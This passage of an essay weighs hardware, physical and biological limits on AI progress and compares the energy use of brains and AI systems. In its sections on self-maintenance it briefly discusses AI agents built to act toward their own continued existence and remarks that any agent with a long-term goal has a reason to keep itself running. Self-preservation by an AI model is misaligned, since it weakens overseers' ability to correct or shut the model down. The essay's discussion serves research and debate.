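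Two of Nvidia's chips allow a rough check. The V100, from 2017, already had 16-bit arithmetic, Tensor Cores and stacked memory. It performed 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second, read 0.9 trillion bytes a second from memory and cost around $10,000. The B200, which reached customers about seven years later, performs 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations and reads 8 trillion bytes. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the price of its generation at $30,000 to $40,000. At $35,000, the gains per dollar are:

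| What a dollar buys | Gain over seven years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 5-fold | 26% |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.5-fold | 14% |
| Arithmetic at the shortest length each chip is built for (16 bits, then 4) | 21-fold | 54% |

Performance per dollar kept improving after 2018. But 16-bit arithmetic improved at only about half the 50% a year that Genewein and colleagues give as the six-decade trend, and memory fell further behind, as Dettmers's argument predicts. The B200 keeps up with the old trend only if one counts the switch to 4-bit numbers, and Dettmers says that kind of gain will run out.

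Memory may now be catching up a little. Dettmers predicted that it would be one of the few parts of a chip to keep improving. In January 2026 Nvidia announced the Rubin chip with a memory bandwidth of up to 22 trillion bytes a second, nearly three times that of the B200.

### Fu's reply

Dan Fu teaches at the University of California San Diego and leads the team at Together AI that writes kernels, the low-level programs that control a chip's calculations. He answered Dettmers within days in an essay, *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises the essay as saying that developers are far from the limits of the chips they already have. Leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-4, used about 20% of their chips' peak arithmetic speed, and inference often uses less than 10%. Fu expects better software, designed together with the hardware, to recover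 much of the rest. Training with 4-bit numbers would also help.

He also calls today's models a lagging indicator, because developers trained the models of late 2025 on older chips. It was not yet clear what clusters of 100,000 or more of the newest chips could do. Even if the late-2025 models had plateaued, that would be little evidence about what newer hardware could do.

This second point is a good answer to anyone who infers a limit from one disappointing release. The point about unused capacity is also correct, but the possible gain is smaller than it seems. Using the same chips perfectly would make training at most five times as productive and inference somewhat more than ten times as productive. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues assume, that gain equals about a year of progress, and a developer can make it only once.

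Much of the idle capacity in inference also comes from the memory bottleneck that Dettmers describes. In the example of the 100-billion-weight model, the arithmetic circuits were idle because the data had not arrived. Better software can reduce how often a chip reads the same weights, for instance by grouping users, but it can't make the memory deliver data faster. The low percentages that Fu cites as room for improvement therefore partly reflect this bottleneck.

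Fu and Dettmers debated in *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), a January episode of The MAD Podcast, and agreed about a good deal. Fu said that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could already help with writing kernels, which he regards as some of the hardest programming. If so, agents can help recover the capacity he thinks is going to waste. Dettmers doubts that scaling can continue, but he is sure that present systems are useful, and he told listeners to use agents or be left behind. In a guide to using agents that he had just published, he also admits that the email system he built with them was slower than Gmail.

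### The forecast a year later

The first of Dettmers's one or two years has passed. He suggested that Google's Gemini model might mark a plateau after which meaningful improvements would stop, but no such plateau has appeared. Genewein and colleagues mention that in 2026 an AI system found and confirmed nearly a thousand security holes in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, and drafted repairs for them. They also mention a single run that produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with computer-checked proofs.

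Those results don't show how much of the progress came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. Dettmers had allowed for better methods, and warned that they could turn expensive hardware into a liability. He predicted that scaling itself will become infeasible by the end of 2027, and that the remaining gains from arranging chips better within a rack or a data centre will run out by then too.

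Builders are acting as if computing capacity can keep growing. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis (2026), a firm that follows the chip industry, counted 60 gigawatts of data centres under construction and predicted that more than 50 gigawatts would open in 2027 alone. It considers 2028 less certain, mainly because of a freeze on permits in Texas. Construction shows what investors expect, and they may be wrong about the returns. But a permit freeze is a regulatory obstacle, not a physical limit like the distance between a processor and its memory.

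Dettmers looks right so far on one smaller point. He expected companies to move some of their work from Nvidia to other chips, including Huawei's. By October, SemiAnalysis was writing about DeepSeek's support for Huawei's Ascend chips and Amazon's progress with its own Trainium chips.

### The outer limits

Even if engineers solve every problem that Dettmers raises, physics and mathematics still set limits. Genewein and colleagues list these limits without quantifying them, but it is easy to estimate roughly how far away they are.

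No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second. A chip running at two billion cycles a second completes two cycles in that time, so a signal takes at least 2,000 cycles to cross a data centre 300 metres long. Optical fibre already carries signals at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so engineers could make them travel at most 1.5 times faster. Switches and other equipment often add more delay than the distance does. Present machines are very close to the limit set by the speed of light, and it already affects how designers arrange them.

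Bremermann's limit is the maximum rate at which a given mass could process information, about 10^50 bits a second per kilogram. It follows from quantum mechanics and the equivalence of mass and energy. A kilogram of current AI hardware processes roughly 10^17 bits a second, 10^33 times less than the limit. Hardware that improved 1.5-fold every year would take almost 190 years to reach it.

The Bekenstein bound limits how much information can fit in a region of given size and energy. For one kilogram of matter within a radius of ten centimetres, the limit is about 2.6 × 10^42 bits. A large solid-state drive holds around 10^15 bits, so storage could in principle become more than 10^27 times denser. Computers are also still far from the Landauer limit on energy.

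The limits from complexity theory concern how the work grows with the size of a problem. For many problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, every known method that guarantees the best answer takes exponentially longer as the problem grows. If the work doubles with every item added, ten years of tenfold annual growth in compute, a ten-billion-fold increase, would let a computer handle only 33 more items. Computers run into this limit every day, but it applies to the hardest cases, and approximate methods often do very well on the cases people care about.

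Some of these limits are also conjectures. If P differs from NP, some problems with easily checked answers have no fast general solution, but nobody has proved that it does. A stronger conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, holds that certain logic puzzles need exponential time in the worst case. Genewein and colleagues count candidate refutations of this hypothesis, from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, among the results of 2026.

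Logic sets limits that no hardware can overcome. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Turing showed that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. These limits apply equally to the slowest and fastest computers, so it makes no sense to ask how far machines are from them. Most researchers think the limits apply to people too, though Genewein and colleagues note that the physicist Roger Penrose has suggested that consciousness may depend on physics no computer can reproduce.

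The remaining entries on the list concern the physical world. Experiments take time to produce results, and no one can observe the world completely.

These limits support Dettmers's argument in one sense, because they apply to brains and computers at the same values. But Bremermann's limit applies to all matter, so the fact that brains and computers share it is almost no evidence about whether computers will stop near the human level. The limit is also 33 orders of magnitude away, too far to constrain either.

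Machines operate far below Bremermann's limit, but they still face practical limits. By the usual estimates, a human brain is also more than thirty orders of magnitude below Bremermann's limit, yet Hofman expects wiring to stop its growth at two or three times its present size. For machines, one of these lower limits is the energy needed to move data.

Brains and chips share that physical constraint and differ only in its degree, but the ways to reduce it differ in kind. Hofman's ceiling holds if the brain keeps its present layout. No organism can redesign that layout during its life, whereas designers can change a chip's layout with each new generation of chips.

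## The case that limits are part of what makes organisms intelligent

Some people think limits helped make organisms intelligent. Others see limits as obstacles, whether they expect machines to outgrow the limits on organisms or run into them.

Two arguments lead to this view. The argument from scarcity is that an organism has little time, a small brain and a slow way of communicating, so it has to use them well. The argument from self-maintenance is that an organism has to keep itself alive, and its goals come from that need. Either condition can occur without the other. A pocket calculator has little memory but does nothing to stay in existence. A bacterium in a rich broth has everything it needs but would die if it stopped repairing itself.

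### One lifetime to learn in

Griffiths gives the most detailed version of the scarcity argument. He argues that human thought has the features it does because limits on time, computation and communication each require particular skills.

Organisms have limited time, so they need to learn from few examples. Someone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would die before seeing them all. The length of a life also affects how long an organism should try new things before settling for what works. A discovery is more useful to someone with many years left to use it, so people should explore when they are young, which may help explain human childhood.

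A learner with little data needs a good inductive bias, which is whatever influences its conclusions besides the data. A gazelle can run soon after birth, so it relies heavily on bias, whereas a robot that learns to move its joints by trial and error relies on data. Engineers have often done better by getting more data than by trying to design a better bias, but people depend on biases that evolution supplied.

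Griffiths illustrates this with metalearning, or learning to learn. One popular method gives a neural network starting weights θ and then lets it learn many tasks, each from a little data. For task t, a single learning step changes the weights to

φₜ = θ − α∇Lₜ(θ)

Here Lₜ is the network's error on the task, ∇Lₜ(θ) gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, and α sets the size of the step. An outer loop then adjusts θ to minimize ΣLₜ(φₜ), the sum of the errors after that step. This gives the network starting weights from which one step reduces the error a lot. Griffiths compares the outer loop to evolution and the inner loop to a lifetime.

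The analogy also shows that scarcity only partly explains why animals learn fast. Each animal has little data to learn from in its lifetime (the inner loop), but evolution (the outer loop) ran on countless animals over hundreds of millions of years. That enormous amount of experience across many lives made it possible for animals to evolve the fast learning that short lives made valuable.

### One brain to think with

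A brain can't add processors when a problem gets harder. People therefore break problems into parts, set subgoals and reuse partial solutions. Griffiths argues that none of this is essential to intelligence, because a system with enough computation could plan all the way to the final goal. Go experts have found some of AI programs' moves alien, and he thinks this is because the moves served no subgoal a person could identify. The programs chose them for a small expected advantage many moves later.

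His other example is the Rubik's cube. Mathematicians have shown that no position needs more than 20 moves, but the shortest solutions have little structure, and Griffiths describes them as a gigantic lookup table. A table of all 43 billion billion positions would be impractically large, so programs combine smaller tables with a search. The fastest human solvers take about 50 moves, but a short booklet can explain their method. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred sequences and work through subgoals, such as completing one side.

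Rational metareasoning, the theory of how to decide what to think about, makes the trade-off exact. An ideal thinker chooses the computation c that maximises

maxₐ E_c[u(a)] − cost(c)

The first term is the expected value of the best action a, given what the computation reveals, and the second is the penalty for the computation. Suppose a rule of thumb gives a result worth 80 points with a penalty of 5, while an exhaustive search gives a result worth 100 with a penalty of 60. The rule of thumb is better, with a net value of 75 compared with 40. If the penalty for computation falls to a tenth of its original level, the search is better, with a net value of 94 compared with 79.5. Reducing the penalty can therefore remove the reason to use a shortcut.

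*Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2019) applies this idea to human thought in general. Psychologists have catalogued many errors in human judgment, while computer scientists admire how many kinds of problem people can solve. Lieder and Griffiths argue that both observations fit a mind that makes good use of limited resources. A shortcut that sometimes fails can still be the best choice after accounting for the time and effort that thinking takes.

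Cohen, Hinaut and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, go further and argue that limits produce abstraction and creativity. One of their examples is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle where the player moves a stack of discs, one at a time, from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Three discs take at least 7 moves and ten take at least 1,023. The same short rule solves both, and someone who can't memorise 1,023 moves has to find it to solve the larger puzzle.

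This is a plausible account of how people come to look for rules, but it doesn't show that only a limited system can find them. Cohen and colleagues supported the contrast by citing work that found no evidence of formal reasoning in language models, only sophisticated pattern matching. That description is hard to reconcile with the computer-checked proofs that AI systems produced in 2026.

### A slow way to communicate

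Griffiths remarks that if people could copy memories, dying might not be so bad, because someone else could keep what the dead person had learned. Since people can't, they teach, which gives a learner with little time the most useful examples. They also use language, which comes closest to copying information between brains. This limit may even have shaped the structure of language. A child hears only a small sample of the possible sentences, so a language passes more easily to the next generation if its speakers can build new sentences from familiar parts.

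Culture lets a population solve problems too big for any one member. Griffiths compares it to an algorithm called a particle filter. Each person holds one hypothesis about the world, and people in the next generation are more likely to learn from those whose hypotheses explained the evidence well. Over time, the distribution of beliefs in the population comes to match the probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign, without anyone calculating them.

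Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, put a number on the communication limit. His "embodiment factor" is the rate at which a system computes divided by the rate at which it communicates. He used these rough figures:

| | Desktop computer | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second | 10 billion | 1 billion billion |
| Bits communicated per second | 1 billion | 100 |
| Embodiment factor | about 10 | about 10^16 |

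The figure for human computing is an estimate of the computation needed to simulate a brain, and Lawrence put a question mark beside it. His lecture notes, *The AI Moment*, express the factor as the time a system needs to communicate one second of its computation, which is 20 minutes for a computer and 5 billion years for a person. Lawrence (2026) still uses these figures, though they are very approximate. The notes' own inputs give a human figure of about 1 billion years if each calculation counts as one bit and about 60 billion if it counts as 64, but the gap between people and computers is huge either way.

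Lawrence compares a person to a Formula One car with bicycle wheels, which needs extraordinary control because so little of its power can reach the road. In his example of how people manage, a man comes home to find his partner sitting in silence and goes to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle, she bursts into tears because she realises he knows her mother has died. A single bit of information is enough because they already understand each other so well.

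The ratio of computation to communication depends on the channel. A language model with 100 billion weights performs about 200 billion operations for each token it writes. With 100,000 possible tokens, each carries at most 17 bits, so the model performs about 12 billion operations per bit. That is about a billion times the ratio for Lawrence's desktop computer, but only about a millionth of the ratio for a person. Copies of a model can exchange far more information through their weights, but a model writing to a person, like a person, has to fit a great deal of computation into a few words.

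### Can engineers make machines frugal?

No machine has unlimited memory or computation, so machines and organisms differ only in how scarce these resources are. Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, argue that finite resources push brains and deep neural networks towards similar solutions. For example, a network might learn to recognise cows by the grass around them, but it would then need an exception for each new setting, such as a beach or a barn. Dittrich and Kinne call the resources these exceptions use a tax, which grows roughly in proportion to their number. Learning a cow's shape may take more resources at first, but the shape is useful in every setting, so this solution uses fewer overall once the settings are varied enough.

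In support, they point to image-recognition networks whose internal activity predicts much of the activity in the visual areas of monkeys' brains, even though the monkeys evolved on tight energy budgets and the networks had plenty of power. But both also process similar images and solve similar tasks, which might explain the resemblance without scarcity. Dittrich and Kinne propose to distinguish these explanations by keeping the network design and the data fixed while varying how much the conditions change. If they are right, varied surroundings matter as much as tight budgets.

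Engineers can also make resources scarcer on purpose. They can remove weights from a network, store each weight in fewer bits, or train a small model on the answers of a large one. They can also subtract points for every token a model uses, which is the cost term in the metareasoning formula. These methods reduce the computing resources needed to run models, but they are weak evidence that scarcity creates ability. A small model trained on a large model's answers, for example, benefits from what the large one learned with far more resources.

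Relaxing a budget also tends to raise performance. In the Artificial Analysis measurements, Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher at the setting that let it work longer, so computing time had limited its score at the shorter setting. Training on a tight budget might still build skills that remain useful when the budget grows. A fair test would train two models with the same total compute, one of them under strict token limits, and then compare them on new problems with the same generous token limit.

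Griffiths expects machines without human limits to be intelligent in a different way from people, and expects machines to resemble people mainly where they face the same limits. His example is a space probe that has little power and a slow link to Earth, so it must learn and decide for itself. AI agents already write plans, divide long tasks into steps and save notes, as people do, partly because a model can take in only so much text at once.

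Language models can also pick up such habits from human writing. A model trained on the Rubik's cube booklet can learn the human method without having a human memory. *The AI Moment* calls language models "human analogue machines" and argues that they picked up aspects of human culture because training forced them to reproduce human literature and art. If so, developers can obtain many products of human limits without imposing the limits. They may not get new ones that way. *From AGI to ASI* raises a similar worry, that such models can't go beyond concepts people have already formed. But in Go, at least, programs using strategies that people found alien became stronger than any person.

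### The need to stay alive

A living cell and a candle flame both need a constant supply of energy, but the cell uses some of its energy to make the parts that keep it going. Jaeger (2023) explains in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* how these parts depend on one another. The cell's metabolism makes proteins and fats. The proteins fold into working shapes only in the right chemical surroundings, which the cell maintains by moving substances in and out through its membrane. The membrane and its pumps are made of these proteins and fats. Biologists call this self-production autopoiesis.

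In 1966 the philosopher Hans Jonas called the constant need for work and energy life's "thermodynamic predicament". An organism that stops working to maintain itself falls apart. Jonas thought this need also gives the organism some independence, because the organism acts on its own behalf. He called this independence "needful freedom".

Jaeger argues that organisms have a goal nobody has to give them, which is to stay alive, and that this goal makes other things matter to them. A bacterium, for example, has a reason to swim towards sugar and away from poison. Jaeger argues that a program has no such stake in what happens, because its owner can store it, erase it and load it again without affecting how well it runs. Its goals come from the people who built or use it.

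Jaeger thinks this also explains how organisms decide what is relevant. Solving a problem requires first choosing which facts to consider. Making that choice by systematic search requires deciding what to search through, which again requires knowing what is relevant. Organisms avoid this regress because their needs already make some things matter. They live in what Jaeger calls a large world, where information is scarce and most problems are poorly defined, whereas an algorithm exists in a small world of code and data in which people have already defined every problem.

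Jaeger concludes that algorithms can reason, solve defined problems and learn in some ways, but can't set their own goals, use common sense, handle ambiguity or invent new ways to represent what they know. In his view, more data and larger networks won't help, because these abilities depend on how a system is organised. A robot body won't help either, as long as people supply the sensors, the motors and the rules that connect them to the program. If artificial general intelligence ever arrives, he expects it to come from a biology laboratory.

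The mathematical results of 2026 don't refute Jaeger, since he lists long proofs among the tasks at which algorithms can beat people. Language models' handling of vague requests is a bigger problem for his argument. Someone can ask for help with a present for a difficult uncle, without defining the problem, and get sensible questions and suggestions. Jaeger would call this mimicry. But if no behaviour could count as more than mimicry, his claim is about how to define agency and implies no limit on what machines can do.

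It is also unclear whether an organism's goals are its own in a way that improves its thinking. Bacteria didn't choose to seek sugar; natural selection made their ancestors that way. Jaeger can reply that a bacterium's own chemistry now sustains the goal, which isn't true of a program. That is a real difference in where goals come from, but it doesn't show that a system must be worse at pursuing goals it was given. People also devote their lives to chess or number theory, which do little to keep them alive.

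### What tadpoles and flatworms can do

Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, take a less absolute position. They start from a definition of intelligence attributed to the psychologist William James, the ability to reach a fixed goal by variable means. They say that some machines already meet this definition, but they find that living things adapt in ways that current AI systems rarely match.

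Experimenters have raised tadpoles with eyes on their tails. The nerves from these eyes reach the spinal cord instead of the brain, but the tadpoles can still learn from what they see. In another experiment, flatworms exposed to barium, which disrupts their cells, lost their heads and then grew new ones that worked despite the barium. The worms did this by changing the activity of only a handful of their tens of thousands of genes, although nothing in their history had prepared them for barium.

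Pezzulo and Levin trace this flexibility to five features of life: autonomy, growth from active parts, constant rebuilding, use of physical constraints, and signalling between parts. They call constraints "a source of strength" because physics and chemistry narrow the possible solutions. Cells are also unreliable, so an organism has to keep working while its parts change or die. Engineers, by contrast, usually make each component so dependable that they can design the rest of the system without considering how it works.

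These experiments show that organisms are flexible, but they can't show that the need to survive makes them so. Every organism maintains itself, so there is no living control group that doesn't. Tadpoles and flatworms also have an evolutionary history of injury and changing bodies, which might have made them flexible anyway. Pezzulo and Levin themselves write that autonomy comes before everything else in organisms, "but not necessarily in artificial systems".

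### Computers that can die

Geoffrey Hinton uses the term "mortal computation" for computing in which what a machine has learned can't be separated from its hardware. *Mortal Computation* (Ororbia and Friston, 2023) adds the need to survive. It defines a mortal computer as one that has a boundary between itself and its surroundings, a model of those surroundings, and internal conditions, such as temperature, that it must keep within limits. The computer learns and acts to preserve those conditions, and its designers develop the hardware and software together. The most advanced kind would also repair and copy itself.

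A system could meet Hinton's condition without meeting the survival condition, or the reverse. A chip could lose everything it had learned when it broke, even if it had never done anything to protect itself. An ordinary, copyable program could monitor its computer's temperature and order spare parts. Evidence that chips of Hinton's kind save energy would therefore not show that a need to survive makes a system more intelligent.

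Ororbia and Friston count several existing systems as mortal computers. One is the homeostat, built by the cybernetician Ross Ashby in the 1940s, which tried one arrangement of its switches after another until its readings returned to a safe range. It could also adapt to some kinds of damage. Xenobots, tiny machines made of frog cells, can heal themselves, push small loads and live for months in a nutrient solution. Cultured brain cells have learned to play the video game Pong, but ordinary software plays it far better, and the laboratory kept the cells fed and alive whether or not they won. Ororbia and Friston call mortal computation only "one possible key" to general intelligence.

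### Testing whether self-maintenance adds an ability

Unlike present AI systems, organisms maintain themselves, and this is a difference in kind. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), which asks whether language models could count as alive, notes that a model has a boundary of sorts, as a file on a computer, but doesn't build that boundary itself. It also discusses the objection that models depend on machines and code they do not make. An experiment could show whether this difference matters for intelligence.

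One could build two agents with the same weights, sensors and computing budget. One would have to obtain its own power and maintain its hardware, and would stop permanently if it failed. The other would be given power and repairs, but would receive the same training and rewards for doing the same chores. The experimenters would then give both agents new problems unrelated to survival. They might move a camera, disable a motor or change the goal halfway through. Pezzulo and Levin recommend tests of this type, with deliberate disturbances, strict controls and an analysis of how each system fails.

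Jaeger's view would gain support if the self-maintaining agent did better on the new problems, but not if it was better only at keeping itself running, which it had practised. The controls matter because an agent with more tasks also gets more varied experience, and that alone could make it more adaptable. The direction of cause also needs checking, because an agent with any long-term goal has a reason to keep itself running, even if somebody else supplied that goal.

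In 2022, Kingson Man, Antonio Damasio and Hartmut Neven tested a simple version of this idea with neural networks whose mistakes could damage their ability to learn. The networks classified pictures of handwritten digits and clothes, and each classification affected the network's own learning rate. When the researchers kept changing which label belonged to which picture, these networks adapted better than ordinary ones, and their advantage was largest when the labels changed fastest. But the researchers had written the rule that connected the pictures to the learning rate, and the networks did nothing to maintain the computers they ran on. The benefit may have come from a well-adjusted learning rate, which engineers can provide without any threat to the network.

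*OpenLife* (2026) describes a more ambitious attempt that uses autonomous agents built on language models. It defines life-like autonomy as acting in ways that contribute to the agent's own continued existence. An agent could meet that definition and still be no better at solving other problems than one whose owner pays for its computer.

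## How much energy brains and AI systems use for the same work

An agent that maintained itself would have to find its own power. Today's AI systems get theirs from their owners, and people disagree about how much these systems need compared with a person. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026) calls brains by far the most energy-efficient computers known, while Sam Altman thinks AI is probably now as efficient.

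Both claims could be right, because Chiel and colleagues are discussing whole machines and Altman is discussing a single answer. Other writers compare the energy used for single arithmetic operations, or the energy it takes to raise a person with the energy it takes to train a model. The results of these comparisons differ by factors of thousands.

### Energy per operation

The Landauer limit on the energy of erasing one bit, which the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961, is

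E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature (300 kelvins) the limit is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. The limit follows from the second law of thermodynamics. A memory cell that holds an unknown bit can be in either of two states, and erasing the bit forces the cell into one of them. The cell becomes more orderly, so its surroundings must become less orderly, which they do by absorbing heat. Brains and machines face almost the same limit, which is 3% higher at body temperature than at room temperature and 18% higher in a chip running at 80 degrees Celsius.

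Only erasing information has this minimum. *The Demon Hidden Behind Life's Ultra-Energy-Efficient Information Processing* (Yanagida, Fujita and Iwaki, 2025) reports that Charles Bennett showed a machine could in principle measure and store information without giving off any heat. A computer that never erased anything could therefore get below the limit, but it would have to work extremely slowly and would need more and more memory. Ordinary chips constantly overwrite their memory, so the limit applies to them.

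Chips also use far more energy than the Landauer limit, the least energy needed to erase one bit. Yanagida and colleagues put the energy of one basic logic operation at about 10^-15 joules, which is 350,000 times the limit. Multiplying two numbers takes more energy because it requires many logic operations and the chip also has to move the numbers. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) uses a working figure of 2.5 × 10^11 arithmetic operations per joule for chips in a training run. Each operation therefore uses 4 × 10^-12 joules, more than a billion times the limit. If engineers cut the energy of a logic operation by a third every year, they would reach the limit in about 31 years.

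To place the brain on the same scale, we would need to know how many operations it performs, and nobody does. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and instead estimated how much computing power would be enough to do every task a brain can do. His main method counts the signals that cross synapses, the connections between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and he thinks an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

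The range is so wide that it decides the comparison:

| FLOP per second needed to match the brain | Operations per joule, at the brain's 20 watts | Power a machine needs, at 2.5 × 10^11 operations per joule | Brain's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5 × 10^11 | 40 watts | 2-fold |
| 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | 4 kilowatts | 200-fold |
| 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 | 400 kilowatts | 20,000-fold |

The choice of chip matters less. Nvidia's B200 draws roughly 1,000 watts and can perform 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 2.25 × 10^12 per joule, nine times the working figure. At that rate, a machine would need only 4 watts to supply 10^13 FLOP per second, less than the brain uses, but 44 kilowatts to supply 10^17. However, chips rarely run at their peak, and a data centre also uses power for cooling.

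Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match the human brain's performance, given the right software. A machine running at that speed on 4 kilowatts would use 200 times as much power as a brain, but this would hardly matter to an employer, because the electricity would cost only 40 cents an hour at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. At 10^17 FLOP per second and the same efficiency, the electricity would cost $40 an hour, more than many people earn.

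His other methods don't narrow the range. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina, the light-sensitive tissue in the eye, does the work of 10^9 calculations a second. Scaling that up to the whole brain gives 10^12 to 10^15. Scaling up from neural networks that predict the signals leaving the retina gives 10^16 to 10^20. If every operation erases at least one bit, the Landauer limit caps a brain running on 20 watts at about 7 × 10^21 operations a second.

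Carlsmith also warns against reading his figures as a count of what the brain does. An engineer can study a steel bridge to work out how many bricks would be enough to build a brick one, but it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to. The same caution applies to the brain's operations per joule in the table, which describe a hypothetical computer that does the brain's work on 20 watts.

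Chiel and colleagues agree that nobody can yet state the brain's efficiency in watts per FLOP, partly because neurons work with continuously varying quantities. They cite an earlier calculation that mimicking a human brain would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year. That calculation started from the Blue Brain Project, which tried to simulate a mouse brain in realistic biological detail. Reproducing a brain's biology is a very different task from doing its work, so one estimate can be 4 kilowatts and another more than a country's energy supply.

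The brain also uses far more energy per signal than the Landauer limit. It runs on about 20 watts and sends 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second, so each signal takes between 2 × 10^-14 and 2 × 10^-12 joules, at least several million times the limit. Yanagida and colleagues suspect that living things are efficient because their molecules exploit random thermal motion. They tracked single molecules of myosin, the protein that makes muscles contract. A myosin head drifts back and forth at random and grips firmly only when it happens to drift forward. By their estimate, about one fluctuation in 3,000 is large enough to be useful, and using these rare fluctuations lets the molecule turn 40% of its fuel's energy into work.

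The head of myosin, a muscle protein, comes close to the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Each cycle uses one molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, which releases only about 29 times that minimum. But a muscle protein's efficiency is weak evidence of how efficiently the brain thinks. On average, the brain uses the energy of at least 200,000 ATP molecules for every signal that crosses a synapse.

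A simpler explanation for the brain's low energy use is that little of it is active at once. Chiel and colleagues write that neurons in the areas that handle memory and decisions are mostly inactive, and that each connects to only a small fraction of the others. A standard AI chip multiplies whole blocks of numbers, including those that hardly affect the result. Doubling the number of neurons in each of two fully connected layers quadruples the multiplications, whereas a brain's energy use grows in proportion to its number of neurons.

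### What a comparison has to specify

Takahashi and Hayashi think any figure for the energy efficiency of intelligence is meaningless until its conventions are stated. They define learning efficiency as

η = ΔI / E

where ΔI is the number of bits of structure that a learner has newly stored about its surroundings and E is the energy it used. If the learner has to reuse its memory, the Landauer limit caps η at about 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule.

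Takahashi and Hayashi's worked example compares two small language models, with 410 million and 1 billion weights, that the same developers trained on the same 300 billion tokens. The larger model predicts text better, so a program that used its predictions to compress a test text would need 2.98 bits per token, rather than 3.44 with the smaller model. Over a billion tokens, that saves about 450 million bits. Training the larger model took an estimated 4.4 billion joules more, so the saving is about 0.1 bits per extra joule. With a test text of ten billion tokens, the same two models would give a figure of 1 bit per joule. Takahashi and Hayashi accept that the result depends on such choices, so they want researchers to report them.

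Their checklist starts with which parts' energy to count. A figure for the chip alone leaves out cooling, sensors and motors. Comparisons also depend on how much energy the system would have used while idle, how long it had to finish, and how the researchers measured the information. They recommend listing training, inference and idle power separately, and optionally adding the energy used to make the hardware.

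A machine's measured energy efficiency depends on what the measurement includes. Suppose a supplier delivers memory that has already been blanked. The machine can copy data into it with almost no heat, so its measured bits per joule can rise without limit if the measurement excludes the energy used for blanking. Including that energy restores the Landauer limit.

Whether to count idle power matters especially for brains. According to Yanagida and colleagues, a brain uses nearly the same power at rest as during hard thought. A minute of thought therefore uses 1,200 joules in total, but almost none of that is an increase over rest. An AI chip also draws power while idle, but its operator can give it other people's work or switch it off.

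### Energy per task

*Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a study in *Joule* by Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, estimates that a typical query to a leading model uses a median of 0.31 watt-hours in an efficient data centre, with the middle half of estimates between 0.16 and 0.60. Altman's figure of 0.34 watt-hours for ChatGPT is close to the median. The researchers argue that well-known public estimates were 4 to 20 times too high because they assumed equipment and methods unlike those of large operators.

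Oviedo and colleagues estimate that long reasoning and tasks for AI agents use more than ten times as much energy per query as shorter work, because the model writes more tokens and each chip can serve fewer users at once. If a tenth of all queries were this long, total energy use could more than double.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, reports a wider spread. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, making videos, reasoning and agents' tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. Converted into time, with 100 watts for a whole human body, these estimates look as follows:

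| Query | Watt-hours | Time a 20-watt brain could run | Time a 100-watt body could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0.31 | 56 seconds | 11 seconds |
| 10 times as much | 3.1 | 9 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 100 times as much | 31 | 1.6 hours | 19 minutes |
| 1,000 times as much | 310 | 15.5 hours | 3.1 hours |

An agent's task that takes 310 watt-hours has to replace about two working days of thinking to break even with the brain alone.

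Image recognition allows a rough comparison between brains and AI systems. Carlsmith estimates that people can recognise about ten images a second, and a whole brain uses 2 joules in a tenth of a second. The visual cortex, which processes what the eyes see, has perhaps 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons. If it uses the same share of the brain's energy, it uses 0.02 to 0.2 joules per image. EfficientNet-B2, a small image-recognition network, needs about a billion operations per image, which takes 0.004 joules at Takahashi and Hayashi's working figure for energy per operation. On these figures, the visual cortex uses 5 to 50 times as much energy per image as the network.

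Carlsmith gives good reasons to doubt that the network and the visual cortex do the same work. The network sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, and nobody knows how many kinds of thing a person can recognise. Networks of this type usually take in smaller images than the visual cortex receives, and they misclassify altered pictures that people would recognise easily. The visual cortex also helps with movement, prediction and learning.

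Writing a letter is closer to what people use language models for. Suppose someone spends half an hour writing one on a laptop that draws 30 watts. The brain uses 10 watt-hours and the laptop 15. If a model drafts the letter instead, and the person spends five minutes requesting and correcting it, the brain and laptop together use about 4.2 watt-hours and the model 0.31. The total falls from 25 watt-hours to about 4.5, most of which the brain and laptop still use.

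But the 25 minutes saved do not reduce the brain's energy use, because the person goes on thinking about something else. Only the laptop's energy use falls, and only if the person closes it. The query therefore mostly adds to the world's energy use. It is still fair to count the brain's 10 watt-hours when comparing how efficiently the person and the AI system write a letter, just as an employer counts the wages.

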